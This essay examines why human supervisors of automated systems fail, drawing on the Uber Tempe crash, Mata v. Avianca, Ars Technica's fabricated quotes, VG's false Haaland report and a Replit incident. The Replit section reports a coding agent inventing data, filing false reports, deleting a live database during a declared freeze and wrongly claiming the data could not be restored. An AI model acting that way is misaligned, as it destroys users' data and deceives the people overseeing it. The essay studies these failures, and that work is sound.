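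| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
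| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but the car did not warn her until it was about 12 feet from the woman.

The operator could have seen the danger without a warning, since streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes out of 31.5. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch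 of road.

Nobody can know exactly what the operator believed about the car, but she had completed a three-week training programme that covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had travelled the route 73 times with the software driving, and told investigators that she routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of how the system operated was not a factor in the crash.

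The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Watching the road was her main task, and a car at 45 miles an hour covers about a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds, so Moray and Inagaki's objection that a sensible operator looks at a reliable instrument only now and then does little to excuse her. It is less certain that the car's good record made her stop watching. She put the phone in place before the drive began, and people stream shows in other dull jobs too. The NTSB inferred the link from earlier research, including the flight simulation of 1993, and had no comparison with how she behaved when driving the car herself.

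Uber had made it easy for the operator to stop watching the road. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for the recording. She now had an extra task and no colleague who might have seen the woman or noticed the phone.

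A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

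The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera system that alerts operators and their supervisors when an operator looks away for several seconds. It also taught operators more about the system's limitations, although the investigation had not found that they lacked this knowledge.

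### Court decisions that did not exist

A lawyer's lack of knowledge about how AI tools fail was central to *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first court cases to expose invented citations. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

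Schwartz told the judge that he thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had never imagined that it could make up a case. He had looked for one of the decisions elsewhere and couldn't find it, which should have stopped him, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, but LoDuca did not check the citations. Their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, which made checking harder, but they could have checked the cases at a law library in an afternoon. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and told the court that they couldn't find several of them.

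A lawyer who knew that language models invent citations would have understood that a case no one could find might be invented. Knowing this would probably have been enough to catch the error here. The press covered the case widely, so if ignorance were the only cause, such filings should have become rare.

Such cases became more common. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The first two totals in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Vaquill (2026), a technology vendor. The right-hand column is calculated from the totals.

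| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | 5.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The latest total includes 1,492 cases from the United States. The list grew almost twice as fast in early 2026 as in late 2025 and has since grown at a steady rate. That could mean the problem has stopped accelerating, or that courts and volunteers can't process cases any faster.

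It is also unclear how much of the earlier growth came from better detection. eDiscovery Today doubts that explanation because better detection should also have uncovered a large number of cases from 2023 and 2024, and it has not. But the list includes only decisions in which a court addressed the problem. If a judge in 2023 never suspected that a citation was invented, there is no such decision to find today.

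Charlotin doesn't claim that the list covers every fake citation, and it can't be used to estimate what share of filings contain one. Some of the parties represented themselves and may never have heard that AI tools invent cases. Lawyers who file invented cases in 2026 are less likely to be unaware of the problem. They may have known about it and been in a hurry, or assumed that a newer or more expensive tool no longer had it.

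### A reporter who knew better

On 13 February 2026, the technology publication Ars Technica ran an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an apparent AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter Benj Edwards said he had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for direct quotes.

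Edwards was a reporter who covered AI. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that he acknowledged the irony of an AI reporter "being tripped up by AI hallucination". He knew this kind of failure well, but by his account he was ill and rushing to finish that day. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* adds that he was working in bed with a fever and very little sleep, and had been trying an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word.

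That last detail suggests he thought this text was a copy because he had asked for one, even if he knew that language models invent things. The original blog was public, and he could have searched it for each quotation in about a minute and found that the sentences weren't there.

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) explains that the publication already had a rule against AI-generated material unless the article labels it and presents it as a demonstration, and that nobody followed the rule in this case. Even with such a rule, a person has to compare each quotation with its source. A second reporter shared the byline and said that, as far as he knew, he had always followed the rule, but the false quotations still got through.

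In April, Ars Technica published a version of its internal AI policy for readers in *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026). According to a summary by the online user zdw, *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, the policy bars reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source. It also bars them from describing a document as reviewed unless they have examined it themselves. This rule is easier to follow than a general duty to be careful, because a tired reporter can still tell whether he has opened the document.

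### The death of Erling Haaland

A simpler newspaper error needed no expertise to detect. In September 2023, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written text saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot on a billionaire's estate. In fact, Haaland had dressed as a Viking for a photo shoot there. Basic Thinking (2023) attributes the mistake to a literal reading of the English word "shoot".

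Anyone who compared the text with the facts of the story would have noticed the error. The claim was also implausible in itself, because the killing of Norway's most famous footballer would have been the biggest news in the country, and here it was a detail in an item about photographs. VG's head of sport, Frode Buanes, apologised and said that it is easy to become less vigilant when AI tools work so well. He added that human supervision was in line with the paper's guidelines. Neither Basic Thinking nor Social Europe, which also describes the episode, reports whether anyone read the sentence before publication.

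According to the essay in Social Europe, the papers its author works with responded by having an editor read every summary before publication. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, describes a similar check in what appears to be VG's own summary tool, where a journalist reviews and rates each text. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK tells readers that its journalists review each summary, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*.

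How much such a review can catch depends on how long it lasts. An editor at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet told Press Gazette that producing a summary takes under 30 seconds, including the human check. If the software needs ten of those seconds, the journalist has at most 20, and someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 80 words in that time. The journalist could read a short summary and notice that it falsely reports a footballer's death, but wouldn't have time to compare it with a long article. A journalist who doesn't already know the article could therefore easily miss a wrong date or a reversed claim.

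VG has had odder errors since then. News Machines reports that VG's editor, Gard Steiro, showed other newsroom leaders some of the mistakes made by VGX, an AI-based news service. One published summary included the system's internal reasoning, and another story mixed Norwegian and Swedish. A Norwegian reader would notice either error at a glance, so probably nobody looked closely before publication.

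### A deleted database

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 company executives. Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was in charge of the agent. He was using it to build an application and posting about the experience on social media as it happened. He said he had declared a freeze, which meant that the agent was to change nothing without his permission.

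Lemkin had already complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false reports. He responded by giving it stricter instructions, but it still had write access to the live database.

The useful precaution was to let the agent work only on a copy of the database. Replit made this harder than it should have been, because its product did not automatically separate the development database from the one in use. After the incident, its chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate them. A professional programmer would probably have insisted on a separate copy from the start, but Replit sells its agent partly to people who aren't programmers.

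The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, but he might have lost the records if he had believed the agent.

### The man who recognised his own words

Shambaugh noticed the invented quotations in the Ars Technica article himself. In a passage that Techdirt reproduces, he calls them "nice quotes" but says he never wrote them. They were plausible and suited his argument, but he knew what his own blog said, so he didn't need to look for signs of AI writing.

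Avianca's lawyers had a similar advantage, because they had access to real court decisions and a strong reason to look up every case that went against their client. Both they and Shambaugh compared the text with information that did not come from the AI system, and neither relied on knowing how language models fail.

A supervisor can sometimes gain this advantage by asking someone who would recognise the error. A reporter can send quotations to the person quoted. The freight analyst can ask a haulier to confirm its total for March, and the haulier will know at once that it hasn't sent its invoices. This takes a short email, but it works only for claims about people who can be reached and have no reason to mislead the supervisor.

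### Errors that nobody reports

Reported cases overrepresent errors that are serious, embarrassing or easy to recognise. Shambaugh could object because the article was public and about him, but most wrong statements aren't about anyone who will read them. Millions of people knew that Haaland was alive, but few would have noticed if VG's summary had given the wrong name for the estate.

Errors that supervisors catch are even less visible. If Edwards had searched the blog and deleted the false quotations, nobody outside the newsroom would have heard of them. We therefore can't work out from these cases how often supervision fails. WAN-IFRA mentions a newsroom that compares each AI-written summary with the version journalists approve. It does this to train its models, but the comparison would also show how many mistakes the journalists had corrected.

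Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a lawyer with a limited subscription fails to find 50 decisions in a year, and 49 of them are real but outside the subscription. Most missing decisions are then real, and Schwartz's assumption that his was merely hard to get seems less foolish. Readers of the ruling see only the invented one. The operator in Tempe had also completed the route dozens of times, and she couldn't tell from those runs which evening would be different. That doesn't excuse watching television, but it helps explain how a dangerous habit could feel safe.

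### What was missing in each case

| Case | Did the supervisor know how the system could fail? | Simplest check or precaution | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes, from training | Watch the road | Attention; a second operator; enforcement of the phone ban |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | No | Find and read each decision | Knowledge; easy access to federal decisions |
| Ars Technica | Yes, in general | Search the blog for each quotation | Rest and time; a second check |
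| VG | Not reported | Compare the text with the original story | Attention, and possibly any review at all |
| Replit | Yes, from earlier incidents | Give the agent only a copy | A technical barrier around the live data |

*Mata v. Avianca* is the only one of these cases in which knowing the failure mode would probably have been enough by itself to catch the error. Schwartz had time to check and had already started, but he didn't know what his failed search meant. Employers can create the same problem by misinforming their staff. According to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, the newspaper company McClatchy tells its journalists that its AI writing tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". A journalist who believes this has no reason to check for invented facts, even if they have time.

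The Ars Technica case is less clear than it looks in the table, because Edwards knew about hallucination in general. Knowing something more specific, such as that a model asked for exact quotations may return a paraphrase, might have prevented the error. If he had been in the habit of searching the source for every quotation, he might have done it even with a fever. But an ill person in a hurry also skips habits, and an editor who asked to see the source of each quotation would have been a more dependable safeguard.

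Knowing more about how the tools fail would have done little to help the Uber operator, who wasn't looking at the road, or Lemkin, who had already seen his agent misbehave. In both cases, the people who designed the arrangement left one person as the last protection against serious harm. Uber could have kept the second operator and found a way to leave Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, as it later did. Lemkin could give the agent orders, but he needed a setting that made the deletion impossible.
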